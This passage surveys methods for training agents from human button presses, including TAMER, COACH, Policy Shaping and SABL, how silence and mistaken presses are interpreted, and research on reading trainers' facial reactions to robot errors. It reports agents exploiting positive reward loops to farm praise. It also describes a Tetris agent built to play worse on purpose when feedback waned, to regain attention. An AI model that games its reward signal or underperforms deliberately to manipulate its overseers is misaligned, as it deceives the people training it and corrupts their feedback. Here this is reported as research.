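VI-TAMER updates the value of every state in each sweep, which is practical only in small tasks where the agent knows the effects of its actions. Knox and Stone therefore also tried updating states near the agent more often than the rest, as a learner in a larger task would have to. Positive feedback then caused problems even when the task never ended, likely because the agent learns the value of nearby praise well before it learns the value of states further away.

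### Counting presses as evidence

TAMER avoids these loops because it uses a press only to label an action. Policy Shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, avoids them by treating a press as evidence about which action is right. According to Bahrpeyma's survey, their algorithm, Advise, treats presses as labels on the policy and uses Bayesian reasoning to combine them with what the agent learns for itself.

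The Bayesian step is short. Suppose that each press is correct with probability C, independently of the others, and that before any feedback the action is as likely to be optimal as not. If the trainer has pressed "good" d more times than "bad" for that action in that state, then

P(action is optimal) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

With C = 0.8, one "good" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. A "good" and a "bad" cancel out, leaving the probability at 0.5. If C is 0.5, the trainer is pressing at random, and the probability stays at 0.5 however often she presses.

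Another press of "good" can only raise this probability, whereas in TAMER a mild press after several strong ones lowers the prediction. But the formula assumes that the trainer's mistakes are independent. A trainer who has misunderstood the task will make the same mistake every time, so the agent will become more and more certain of something false. The formula also assumes that she judges each action by whether it is optimal, at every stage of training. If she praises a clumsy grasp because it is better than the last one, the formula treats her praise as evidence that the clumsy grasp is optimal.

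### COACH: the trainer as critic

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues designed COACH for trainers who praise improvement. They introduced it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* as a variant of *actor-critic* learning. In actor-critic learning, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. COACH uses the trainer's feedback in place of the critic.

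Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and π(s,a) for the probability of taking action a in state s. After feedback f, COACH makes this change:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Moving θ along the gradient ∇π(s,a) makes the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction and disapproval moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for the agent getting feedback more often on actions it is already more likely to take.

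Suppose an arm is equally likely to grasp the can or the wrong object, and the trainer presses "bad" after it grasps the wrong one. With a step size of 0.1 and a standard softmax policy that has one preference number for each grasp, the probability of grasping the can rises from 50% to 52.5%. A TAMER arm would switch completely to the can after the same press.

If the feedback equals the action's Q-value or its advantage, these updates lead, on average, towards a policy that no small change could improve. More generally, the feedback can be the Q-value minus any amount that doesn't depend on the action. The trainer can't see the agent's policy directly, so she has to estimate it from what the agent does.

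A real-time version has to deal with late and infrequent presses. It matches each press with the action from d steps earlier, and it keeps a running record, called an *eligibility trace*, of what the agent has been doing:

e ← λe + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

θ ← θ + α f e

The trace uses the state and action from d steps ago, and λ sets how quickly older actions fade from it. MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a robot that acted every 33 milliseconds, with d = 6, a delay of about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary presses of +1 and −1 they set λ to 0.95, so an action's credit halved every 0.45 seconds. A separate button gave +4 with λ = 0.9999. With that setting, an action from two minutes earlier keeps about 70% of its credit, so the trainer could use the button to reward a whole sequence of behaviour.

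### Do trainers grade on improvement?

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on how the agent has been behaving by having online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

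The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant saw one of these behaviours on the first two walks. On the third walk every dog took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step.

| First two walks | Mean feedback on the third walk's first step | Median | Expected if feedback is an advantage |
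|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | About zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

People who had watched a dog behave badly mildly approved of the same step that everyone else disapproved of. This is strong evidence against any method that assumes people always judge a given action the same way, including Policy Shaping and the simplest form of TAMER.

The advantage interpretation predicts the change of sign, but it doesn't fit the "alright" group. If a dog always takes the same step, V equals the Q-value of that step, and the advantage is zero. People gave the "alright" dog −18.3, which is significantly below zero. The interpretation also predicts the harshest feedback for the good dog that had got worse, but its mean feedback was slightly milder than the unchanged dog's, and the difference was not significant.

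People may have compared the dog with what they expected it to have learned. They had already corrected the "alright" dog for two whole walks, and it took the same detour a third time. Or they may have judged the step against the shortest route, with some credit for improvement. The study can't separate these explanations because it compared the groups on a single step.

A harsh trainer doesn't necessarily harm learning in COACH. If she marks every action in a state 18 points too low, the errors cancel on average because she subtracts the same amount from each action. They no longer cancel when a long eligibility trace is combined with a task that ends at the goal. Each extra step then adds a penalty, so the agent learns to finish sooner. If the trainer is too generous by the same amount, the agent learns to take longer.

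### The same action, praised and then punished

Suppose an agent can choose between three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. At first it nearly always takes the worst one, so V is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of +5. Later it nearly always takes the best one, so V is about 10 and the middle action has an advantage of −5. MacGlashan and colleagues regard praising an action and later punishing it as a good way to teach, because the agent gets some guidance before it has found the best action.

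COACH can use both pieces of feedback. The +5 makes the middle action more common while it is still an improvement, and the −5 makes it less common once the agent can do better. TAMER gets two contradictory labels for the same action. If it weights them equally, it predicts 0, which would still rank the middle action below the best one as long as the best action's label stays positive.

But praise for the best action fades too. If the trainer thinks the agent takes the best action nine times in ten and the middle one otherwise, V is 9.5 and the best action's advantage is only 0.5. If she keeps pressing, TAMER's prediction for the best action falls towards 0.5. Its prediction for the middle action may still be the +5 earned early on, because the agent has stopped taking that action and so that prediction hasn't been updated. The agent then goes back to the middle action, and the trainer has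 to punish that choice before the agent will improve again. Giving more weight to recent feedback, as Knox and Stone recommend, helps correct the mistake sooner but also makes the praise fade faster.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay by giving a burst of rapid presses, which TAMER adds up into one large label, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this with a single press, it drove forward. The single press was a much smaller label than the burst, so it lowered TAMER's prediction for staying below its prediction for moving. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

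They also used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple, such as following the ball. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, did the same with the cylinder, and then put out both so that the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then pressed +4 to reward the whole approach. TAMER learned only the three simple behaviours. It forgot parts of the ball routine while learning the cylinder routine, and its credit window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds was too short for the lure.

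The trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately let praise fade and scaled it to the improvement, the pattern COACH is designed for. The experiment therefore shows what COACH can do with a trainer who knows how it works, but not how often TAMER would forget when trained by ordinary users.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to a neural network that worked from the Minecraft screen. This version, Deep COACH, stores each press with up to ten of the steps that led to it, and reuses stored presses as Deep TAMER does. It learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, with fewer than 100 presses and 10 to 15 minutes of training for each task. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but needed many more presses before its behaviour changed. On patrol it kept stopping, and in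 some runs it lost what it had learned and never recovered. The trainers were again two of the authors, and they slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react.

COACH assumes that feedback depends on how the agent is currently behaving, which makes stored feedback a problem. If a mediocre action deserved praise only while the agent was performing badly, replaying that praise later teaches the wrong lesson. Deep COACH adjusts each stored step for how much more or less likely the agent has become to take that action, but it doesn't change the feedback itself. This may have contributed to the occasional lapses that Arumugam and colleagues saw late in training, when a few updates from stored feedback sent the agent across the middle of the room. It usually recovered after a few more updates.

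In the gold-block task, most of the early presses were negative and the trainers gave relatively little praise, so the bias towards positive reward that Knox and Stone observed isn't universal. It may depend on how badly the agent performs at first and whether the trainer knows how the agent will use her feedback.

### When the designer doesn't know which kind of feedback to expect

A designer usually can't tell in advance how a user will give feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) looked for a version of COACH that would work with three kinds of feedback: the immediate task reward, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matched the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage.

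They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy with either of the first two, because it ignores the discount factor γ. Suppose that turning left earns 4 now and 10 on the next step, while turning right earns 10 now and nothing after that. Turning left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it always turns left.

Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and doesn't let the trace fade within an episode. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. They also compare it with TAMER and Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid, using feedback that follows each definition exactly.

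| Feedback | Original COACH | E-COACH | TAMER | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate task reward | Can end up suboptimal | Converges | Did poorly | Converges |
| Matches the intended policy (1 or 0) | Can end up suboptimal | Converges | Did well | Converges |
| Advantage | Should converge | Converges | Had difficulty | Did well, but without a proof |

TAMER fails when feedback consists of immediate task rewards because it is designed for feedback that already takes the future into account. Advantage feedback is safe for the original COACH because later advantages average out to zero under the agent's own policy, so they add nothing to the credit for earlier actions.

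The proof for 1-or-0 feedback compares policies by the feedback they would collect over an endless run, in which a perfect agent earns 1 at every step, so it doesn't cover a task that ends when Fido reaches the door. In that task, a perfect Fido earns ten 1s and stops, while a Fido who paces up and down earns a 1 on every second step forever. E-COACH passes each 1 back to all the earlier steps of the episode, so it would have the same incentive to loop as Q-learning unless the designer lets the feedback continue after the goal, as Knox and Stone did for VI-TAMER.

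Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey classifies these methods by what they do to the task reward. TAMER and Deep TAMER replace it, while Policy Shaping and COACH leave it unchanged and act on the agent's choices or on the policy update, which the survey calls "reward-adjacent guidance". The survey reserves "reward shaping" for methods that add a term to the task reward, the only group to which the result of Ng and colleagues applies directly. It lists a proof of local convergence for COACH, but only experimental support for TAMER and Policy Shaping. These categories are Bahrpeyma's own, and the survey is not an exhaustive review. The survey also takes the virtual-dog study to show that trainers reward improvement over current behaviour, an interpretation that fits the +9.8 much better than the −18.3.

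### Reinforcement or communication

Ho and colleagues propose that the trainer uses feedback to tell the agent which actions are right. The loops, the fading praise and the changes of verdict all look like mistakes if she is instead trying to give it incentives. When parents give a two-year-old sweets for using the toilet, they hope he will conclude that using the toilet is the right thing to do, not that it is a good way to get sweets. Ho and colleagues call using feedback to teach what is right *communication*, and using it as an incentive *reinforcement*.

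They model a learner who treats feedback as communication by asking which target policy π* would best explain everything the teacher has done so far:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

P(π*) is how plausible the target seemed before any feedback. Each other factor is the probability that the teacher would give that feedback for that action if π* were the target. In the simplest version, the teacher rewards actions that match the target and punishes those that don't. Policy Shaping uses a similar inference, but for individual actions rather than the whole behaviour.

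Positive reward cycles can be used to test which kind of learner people have in mind. Someone setting incentives should avoid creating a cycle, or give less for the intermediate steps as soon as the learner exploits one. Someone signalling which steps are right has no reason to worry about cycles. A first study, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), included two experiments with virtual animals, one on isolated actions and one on learning over time. In both, people's feedback fitted the signalling model better than the incentive model.

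The 2019 paper expanded this into three sets of experiments. People gave feedback on individual steps taken by virtual dogs, then on a single dog programmed to improve, and finally on learning algorithms that responded to them. Some algorithms treated the feedback as a reward to maximise, and others treated it as a signal. In all three sets, people had a strong tendency to use feedback to communicate.

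The third set matters most, because a loop alone doesn't prove that someone is communicating. An owner might hand out biscuits at every step because she thinks dogs don't plan ahead, and for a short-sighted dog the loop is harmless. Or she might assume the dog wants to get into the house anyway. When an algorithm exploits the loop, she can see that her incentives have failed and has a chance to change them.

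In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it conveys the message.

If feedback is communication, an agent that simply accumulates it is misreading the trainer, and that is a better reason to abandon the reward interpretation than the loops are. Shah and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the 2019 experiments, and note that immediate task reward is not a typical choice for human trainers. But the experiments don't show which of the other three interpretations is right. Under the simplest signalling model, a detour is wrong and deserves punishment whatever the dog did before, yet people who had watched a bad dog gave the detour mild approval. The same button press can mean "correct" or "better", and these people perhaps meant "better".

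## What it means when the trainer says nothing

An agent also has to interpret the steps at which no press comes, and these are usually the great majority. If the sorting arm grasps an object and the trainer presses nothing, there are several possible reasons:

- She is satisfied with the arm and sees no need to keep praising it.
- She presses only when the arm makes a mistake, which means that this grasp was right.
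- She presses only when the arm does well, which means that this grasp was wrong.
- She can't tell whether the grasp was a good one.
- She is tired of pressing, or she wasn't watching.

How an agent should interpret silence can depend on what the researchers told the trainer. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes an experiment in which Cederborg and colleagues told trainers that the agent would take silence as either approval or disapproval. These instructions changed what the trainers meant by silence, and the agent needed the matching interpretation to do well.

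### Skipping the silent steps

TAMER skips its update when the trainer doesn't press a button. Counting silence as a reward of 0 would gradually erase the effect of earlier praise. If an agent averages its feedback, an action that earned one "good" and then nine silences scores 0.1, so it ranks below an action tried once and praised once, which scores 1.

Skipping the silent steps avoids this problem, but it discards information if the trainer is silent more often after right actions than after wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose she punishes nearly every wrong grasp and rarely praises a right one. Ten silent grasps of a can are then strong evidence that she wants cans, but TAMER learns nothing from them.

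Experiments with simulated trainers can hide this loss. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* gave its simulated trainers a fixed probability of responding at each step, whether the agent was doing well or badly. Silence from such a trainer carries no information, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring it.

### Silence as evidence

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan et al., 2014) proposed strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), a method that interprets silence according to the trainer's habits. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng et al., 2015) gave a longer account with more experiments.

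SABL assumes that the trainer first decides whether the action was right, and misjudges it with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. The table gives the probability of each response for a trainer who punishes nine in ten of the actions she thinks are wrong but praises only one in ten of those she thinks are right (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1, ε = 0.05).

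| Response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) = 0.095 | ε(1 − μ⁺) = 0.005 |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) = 0.045 | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) = 0.855 |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ = 0.86 | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ = 0.14 |

Suppose the arm starts with a probability of 0.5 that the can is the right object to grasp. It grasps the can, and the trainer says nothing. Bayes' rule gives

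P(can is right | silence) = (0.86 × 0.5) / (0.86 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.5) = 0.86

A second silence raises the probability to 0.97. One press of "good" would have raised it from 0.5 to 0.95, so two silences from this trainer are slightly stronger evidence than one press.

If the trainer had the opposite habits (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9), the first silence would lower the probability to 0.14. If the two rates are equal, silence is equally likely after a right or a wrong action, so the probability stays at 0.5 and TAMER's rule of skipping silent steps is correct. The meaning of an explicit press doesn't depend on μ⁺ or μ⁻, because they cancel out of the calculation.

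The model has no term for a trainer who has stopped watching. Suppose the error-punishing trainer leaves the room while the arm grasps the wrong object five times. SABL would treat each silence as approval, and its estimate of the probability that this object is the right one would climb from 0.5 to 0.9999. When she returned, she would have to press "bad" four times before the arm changed its choice. The 2021 survey mentions separate work on detecting inattentive trainers, which an agent that relies on silence would presumably need to do.

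### Estimating the trainer's habits

An agent rarely knows μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. Loftin and colleagues developed a second version, I-SABL (I for "inferring"), which estimates them during training. Once explicit feedback has made the right action clear in some situations, the agent can check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after right actions or wrong ones.

I-SABL starts by treating every combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ as equally likely. It then alternates between estimating the trainer's habits from its current guess at the desired behaviour, and revising that guess in light of the habits. In each situation it picks the action with the highest score:

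α(n₊ − n₋) + βn₀

Here n₊, n₋ and n₀ are the number of times the trainer has praised, punished and stayed silent after that action. The weight α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. β is positive if she tends to be silent after right actions, negative if she tends to be silent after wrong ones, and close to zero if silence is uninformative.

Loftin and colleagues tested both versions in a simulated grid world with 192 possible target behaviours. The table shows the average number of steps each learner took to identify the right one.

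| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, ignoring silence | SABL, correct habits | SABL, opposite habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards right actions | 68.7 | 152.8 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Mostly punishes errors | 76.2 | 190.9 | 51.3 | Usually failed |

With the error-punishing trainer, I-SABL needed about 15 explicit presses, compared with 37 for the version that ignored silence. Assuming the wrong kind of trainer was much worse than assuming nothing, because the agent took silence after mistakes as approval, or silence after right actions as disapproval. These trainers followed the exact model the algorithms assume, so the numbers are probably a best case.

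### What human trainers did

In the human experiments, people taught a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places around the edge, and the dog ran in one of four directions. The first group of volunteers included many people recruited for their experience with dogs. The second group consisted of paid online workers, some of whom trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog. Loftin and colleagues sorted the training sessions by whether the person had responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones.

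| Responded to most of the | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Online workers (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong actions | 93 | 446 |
| Right actions only | 125 | 59 |
| Wrong actions only | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 10 |

People who commented only on errors were very rare in both groups. When a trainer's silence had a consistent meaning, it nearly always meant that the action was wrong. Dog trainers commonly take the same approach, giving treats for good behaviour and withholding them otherwise. But the table covers short sessions of an easy task, and people might behave differently with a household robot that is nearly always right.

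One study compared SABL with two learners that treated presses as numerical rewards. Volunteers taught the dog the complete task in 53% of sessions with SABL, versus 17% and 19% with the others. This version of SABL assumed that μ⁺ and μ⁻ were equal, so it ignored silence, and its advantage must have come from how it interpreted the presses.

Only the second volunteer study tested whether it helps to interpret silence. I-SABL learned the complete task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which ignores silence. The difference is large, but only 26 people finished training at least one dog. They came from dog-training forums, and in about three-quarters of the sessions they began by rewarding right actions and ignoring mistakes. I-SABL's advantage would probably have been smaller with the online workers, because most of them responded to nearly everything.

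Some trainers also changed their habits partway through. In 7% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the trainer switched from rewarding only right actions to responding to both right and wrong ones. One participant described ignoring mistakes throughout but rewarding right actions only at random once the dog had improved. By then, this participant's silence after a right action meant little. I-SABL assumes fixed habits, so it cannot represent such a change.

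### Feedback tapers off

In the Super Mario study at the Amsterdam science museum, Li and colleagues counted how many of every 200 steps received feedback, using data from 498 of the 561 visitors. The count rose early in training and then fell sharply in all four versions of the experiment, including the ones in which trainers could see how their agents ranked against those of their family or friends.

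This decline could mean that people were tired, satisfied, or giving less praise because the agent had stopped improving, as COACH would predict. The museum's software let trainers separate one of these cases from the rest by pressing the space bar. This switched to a "not training" mode, which froze what the agent had learned and let them watch it play.

An agent could also try to win back its trainer's attention. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues designed a Tetris agent that deliberately played worse when feedback became less frequent. The agent kept a running measure of how often its trainer responded, weighted so heavily towards recent moves that a single move without feedback, after steady feedback, cut it from 1 to 0.2. The lower the measure, the more likely the agent was to choose a move it predicted the trainer would dislike.

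Thirty people trained this agent, 19 trained an ordinary TAMER agent, and another 30 trained an agent whose bad moves followed a different trainer's feedback record. The third group was included to test whether any misbehaviour draws feedback, or only misbehaviour that responds to the trainer's own silence.

Across all participants, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, since deliberate mistakes are hard to notice in an agent that already plays badly. Among these trainers, the 10 with the responsive agent gave more feedback than the 16 with the ordinary one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

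The evidence that misbehaviour hurt learning is stronger. Knox and colleagues tested what each agent had learned with the deliberate mistakes switched off, and both misbehaving groups cleared significantly fewer lines than the ordinary TAMER agents. The researchers suggest that the extra feedback was about poor moves, which doesn't help an agent choose between two good ones. The trainers may also have become frustrated and given worse feedback.

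Competition seems a better way to keep people involved. Li and colleagues cite their earlier experiments, in which rankings led trainers to give more feedback and produced better agents. In the Mario study, rankings improved the agents' performance, but the increase in feedback was not significant.

### A model in place of the trainer

The usual solution for an absent trainer is a model that has learned to imitate her scoring. In GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues trained this model while the person was still scoring the agent, and set aside one in five runs to check that it had not merely memorised the others. After the person left, the agent trained for another ten minutes on the model's scores.

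The agents stayed ahead of those trained without human feedback, but this doesn't show how much the model contributed after the person left. Zhang and colleagues plotted the model's predictions on unseen runs, but didn't measure its accuracy or compare GUIDE with a version that received no feedback after the person left. The unseen runs also came from the period when the person was present. As the agent improves, it may reach situations the person never scored, where the model can only extrapolate.

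GUIDE records feedback at every step, so if a trainer looks away while the pointer rests on "good", the system would presumably keep recording approval of everything the agent does.

The model also averages over any change in the trainer's standards, and the average can reverse her ranking. Suppose she scores wandering through the maze at 0.8 early on, but later scores it at 0.2 and heading straight to the treasure at 0.6. If three-quarters of the wandering happened early, the model will predict 0.65 for wandering. Once the trainer has left and can't correct it, the model will reward wandering more than heading for the treasure.

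Ji and Chen reduce this problem in Pref-GUIDE by using five-second comparisons. In the example, any late window that contains both behaviours would rank the treasure above wandering, whatever the trainer thought of wandering ten minutes earlier. This works if she has become stricter about everything, but less well if she has changed her mind about what she wants.

The museum visitors often changed their minds. Li and colleagues saw them teach Mario first to run to the right, which earns the most points, and later to pick up mushrooms, which earn none. Mario had to unlearn running, and his score fell. Comparisons from early in such a session would favour running, and later ones would favour mushrooms. A model trained on all of them would have no indication of which goal was current.

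### When the press is wrong

People also press the wrong button. Loftin and colleagues estimated that about 8.5% of the volunteers' presses were mistakes, compared with about 3.4% of presses by online workers training the dog or the robot. One participant kept mixing up the buttons, and another had trouble with the timing.

*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) examines how such errors affect Deep COACH. If most presses are right, the agent will eventually learn the correct behaviour with unlimited feedback, but limited feedback can mislead it. Suppose two presses in five are wrong, independently of one another, and the agent goes with the majority. With five presses on an action, the majority is wrong 32% of the time. It takes about 100 presses to reduce this to 2%, far more than most people will give.

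The paper's solution is to train a classifier that separates presses that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. A further step, active relabelling, corrects the latter so the agent can still learn from them. With limited feedback, the classifier alone improved on Deep COACH, and relabelling improved the results further. But the classifier learns from examples that can also be wrong. In one test, the version without relabelling learned poorly because errors in the feedback had also made its classifier less accurate.

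## What people's faces show when an agent succeeds or fails

A camera can record a trainer's face at every step, including the many steps when she presses no button, and it can record an observer who has no buttons equally well. Software can measure facial movements fairly directly, but psychologists disagree about how much anyone can infer from a smile or a lowered brow.

### From muscle movements to a verdict

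Researchers commonly describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which breaks an expression down into *action units*, the visible movements of individual muscles or small muscle groups. Action unit 4 lowers the brows, and action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, as in a smile. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies of reactions to consumer products, counts nine action units in the upper face and 18 in the lower, plus codes for 14 head positions and movements. FACS describes only movements and positions, and has no code for anger or joy. Researchers assign emotions afterwards, and the review found that some had done so in ways that disagree with FACS.

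Programs such as OpenFace estimate action units from ordinary video. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) used it in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* to extract 43 numbers from each frame, 30 times a second: whether each of 18 action units was present, how strong 17 of them were, where the head was and how it was turned, and how well the program had tracked the face. Some systems also estimate *valence*, or how pleasant the person's feelings are. Unlike head position, valence is an interpretation of the person's movements, though both may be stored in the same data file.

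Suppose the sorting arm drops a can and the observer smiles. The software detects that the corners of her lips went up. To use this as feedback, the agent would have to infer an emotion from the movement (she is amused) and then a judgement from the emotion (she thinks dropping the can was bad). Because people find some failures funny, the agent could correctly infer that she is amused but wrongly conclude that she approved.

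An agent can also learn to link facial movements directly to events, without inferring emotion, from recordings labelled with what the robot did. Most of the error detectors below work this way. They don't require a theory of emotion, but they do rely on people's faces moving in similar ways when similar things happen.

### The dispute over facial expressions

The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), each with a characteristic facial expression that people everywhere share. *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images* recounts his finding that people from Western and Eastern cultures largely agreed on which emotion word fitted which face. The idea remains popular. In a poll of hundreds of prominent emotion researchers, 80% agreed that certain expressions are universal.

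When people agree on how to label an expression, that is evidence of what they see in a face, and this research has traditionally used posed faces. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) distinguishes what people see in a face from what expressions people produce and how accurately others can infer their feelings from them. An agent watching an observer needs answers about the last two.

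In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies of adults from different cultures, infants, children and people blind from birth. They conclude that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that these expressions are not reliable or specific enough for anyone to tell what a person feels from their face. An expression is *reliable* if people usually show it when they feel the emotion, and *specific* if they rarely show it otherwise. A scowl, for example, often communicates something other than an emotion.

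*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites a meta-analysis of how reliably facial expressions accompany emotions, covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, people showed the predicted expression in about 22% of emotional episodes, and the correlation between expression and emotion was 0.31. Defenders of basic emotion theory can accept these figures and still argue that each emotion has its own expression. They attribute the missing expressions to factors such as social rules about what to show, deliberate control of feelings, differences in facial muscles and measurement error.

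Crivelli and Fridlund (2018), in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, reject the idea that faces express inner states at all. They argue that people use facial displays to influence whoever they are dealing with. A smile invites the other person to play or be friendly, and a scowl pressures them to give in. Much of the evidence comes from moments when feelings and audiences come apart:

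- Bowlers smiled when they turned round to face their companions, not when they made a strike.
- Only about 20% of judo fighters who won a medal match showed the predicted happy smile. Among fighters who smiled at the end of a match, smiling went with engaging the audience, not with winning.
- People who left a laboratory and unexpectedly found a bright green room looked more surprised if they were with friends than if they were with strangers or alone, although they reported similar amounts of surprise.
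- Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed gasp, Ekman's expression of fear, as a threat.

People also make faces when they are alone, which is an obvious objection to this theory. Crivelli and Fridlund answer that these faces are meant for an imagined audience, or for an object treated as a social partner, such as a drinks machine that won't give change. This makes their theory hard to refute, since almost any solitary expression could have an imagined audience. Crivelli and Fridlund make a similar complaint about basic-emotion researchers, who can explain any missing expression by a social rule. But when some experiments varied who people believed was watching along with them, their faces changed accordingly.

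A third approach, appraisal theory, may suit an agent better than the other two. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes the idea that different parts of a facial expression come directly from different evaluations of an event. If so, an agent could try to infer the evaluation, which is what it needs, without naming an emotion. It would still have to learn which movements go with which evaluations for each person.

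The disagreement affects where an agent can expect to see reactions. If Crivelli and Fridlund are right, people should show more on their faces with a friend beside them than alone with a machine. Stiber and colleagues' hallway study of the coffee-making robot fits this prediction. Everyone in a group reacted to the robot's errors, while some people on their own did not. However, people in groups were also reacting to each other.

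### Reactions to a coffee robot

Customers reacted to nearly all of the coffee robot's errors, but a camera might not have detected those errors from faces. The two people who coded the recordings by hand knew when the errors had happened and counted any kind of behaviour, including speech and walking away. It is more useful to compare what customers did during errors with what they did the rest of the time.

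| Behaviour | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

The columns count different things, so they aren't a detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Interactions lasted more than five minutes on average, which gave customers plenty of time to smile for other reasons. Shocked expressions and grimaces are still clearly more specific to errors than smiles are. Even if no error produced both, though, they would cover only 44% of errors. The best single clue in the table is a hand reaching in to help, which a camera pointed at the face would miss.

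Faces were more informative in the laboratory. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, 23 people worked near a robot arm, and the average intensity of 16 action units differed between frames with an error and frames without. Only the brow lowerer, which many people would expect to see in a frown, showed no difference. Two participants reacted every time the robot picked something up, even after a practice task, so their reactions revealed little about whether it had made a mistake.

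### Detecting failure in a new person's face

A difference in averages can be real but too small for a program to classify a single reaction. How well a detector works also depends heavily on whether its training data included the person.

In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people short videos of robot failures, human failures and uneventful scenes. A webcam filmed the participants' faces while a neckband with two infrared cameras filmed their chins and cheeks from below. After excluding five people, mostly because of poor neckband recordings, the researchers trained models to detect whether a person was reacting to a failure.

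| Input | New people | Same person, trained on 5% of their data |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam with OpenFace | 60.6% | 78.8% |
| Neckband | 65.8% | 84.7% |

About 58% of the frames came from uneventful videos, so a program that always answered "no failure" would be about 58% accurate. The webcam detector barely beat that on new people. It looks somewhat better if failures and uneventful scenes count equally, averaging 63% accuracy across the two, compared with 50% for guessing.

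The results for a familiar person are much better, but probably too optimistic. The researchers picked the 5% at random from the same session, so the detector could train on one moment of a reaction and be tested on the next. A robot calibrated to its owner one day would have to recognise her reactions the next day, in different light and when she is in a different mood.

The same problem affects a higher accuracy reported in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025). The researchers filmed 26 people talking to a robot that failed several times in a row, and trained a separate model for each person. Using the face alone, the best model distinguished frames before the first error from frames after it with 93.5% accuracy. But the researchers shuffled the frames before dividing them into training and test sets, and labelled everything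 after the first error as "error", so a model could do well by recognising the later part of the conversation, for example from a change in posture. They did not test the models on new people.

A series of public competitions called ERR@HRI has tested detectors on people who were not in the training data. For each competition, the organisers published recordings, or measurements taken from them, and a baseline detector for other teams to beat.

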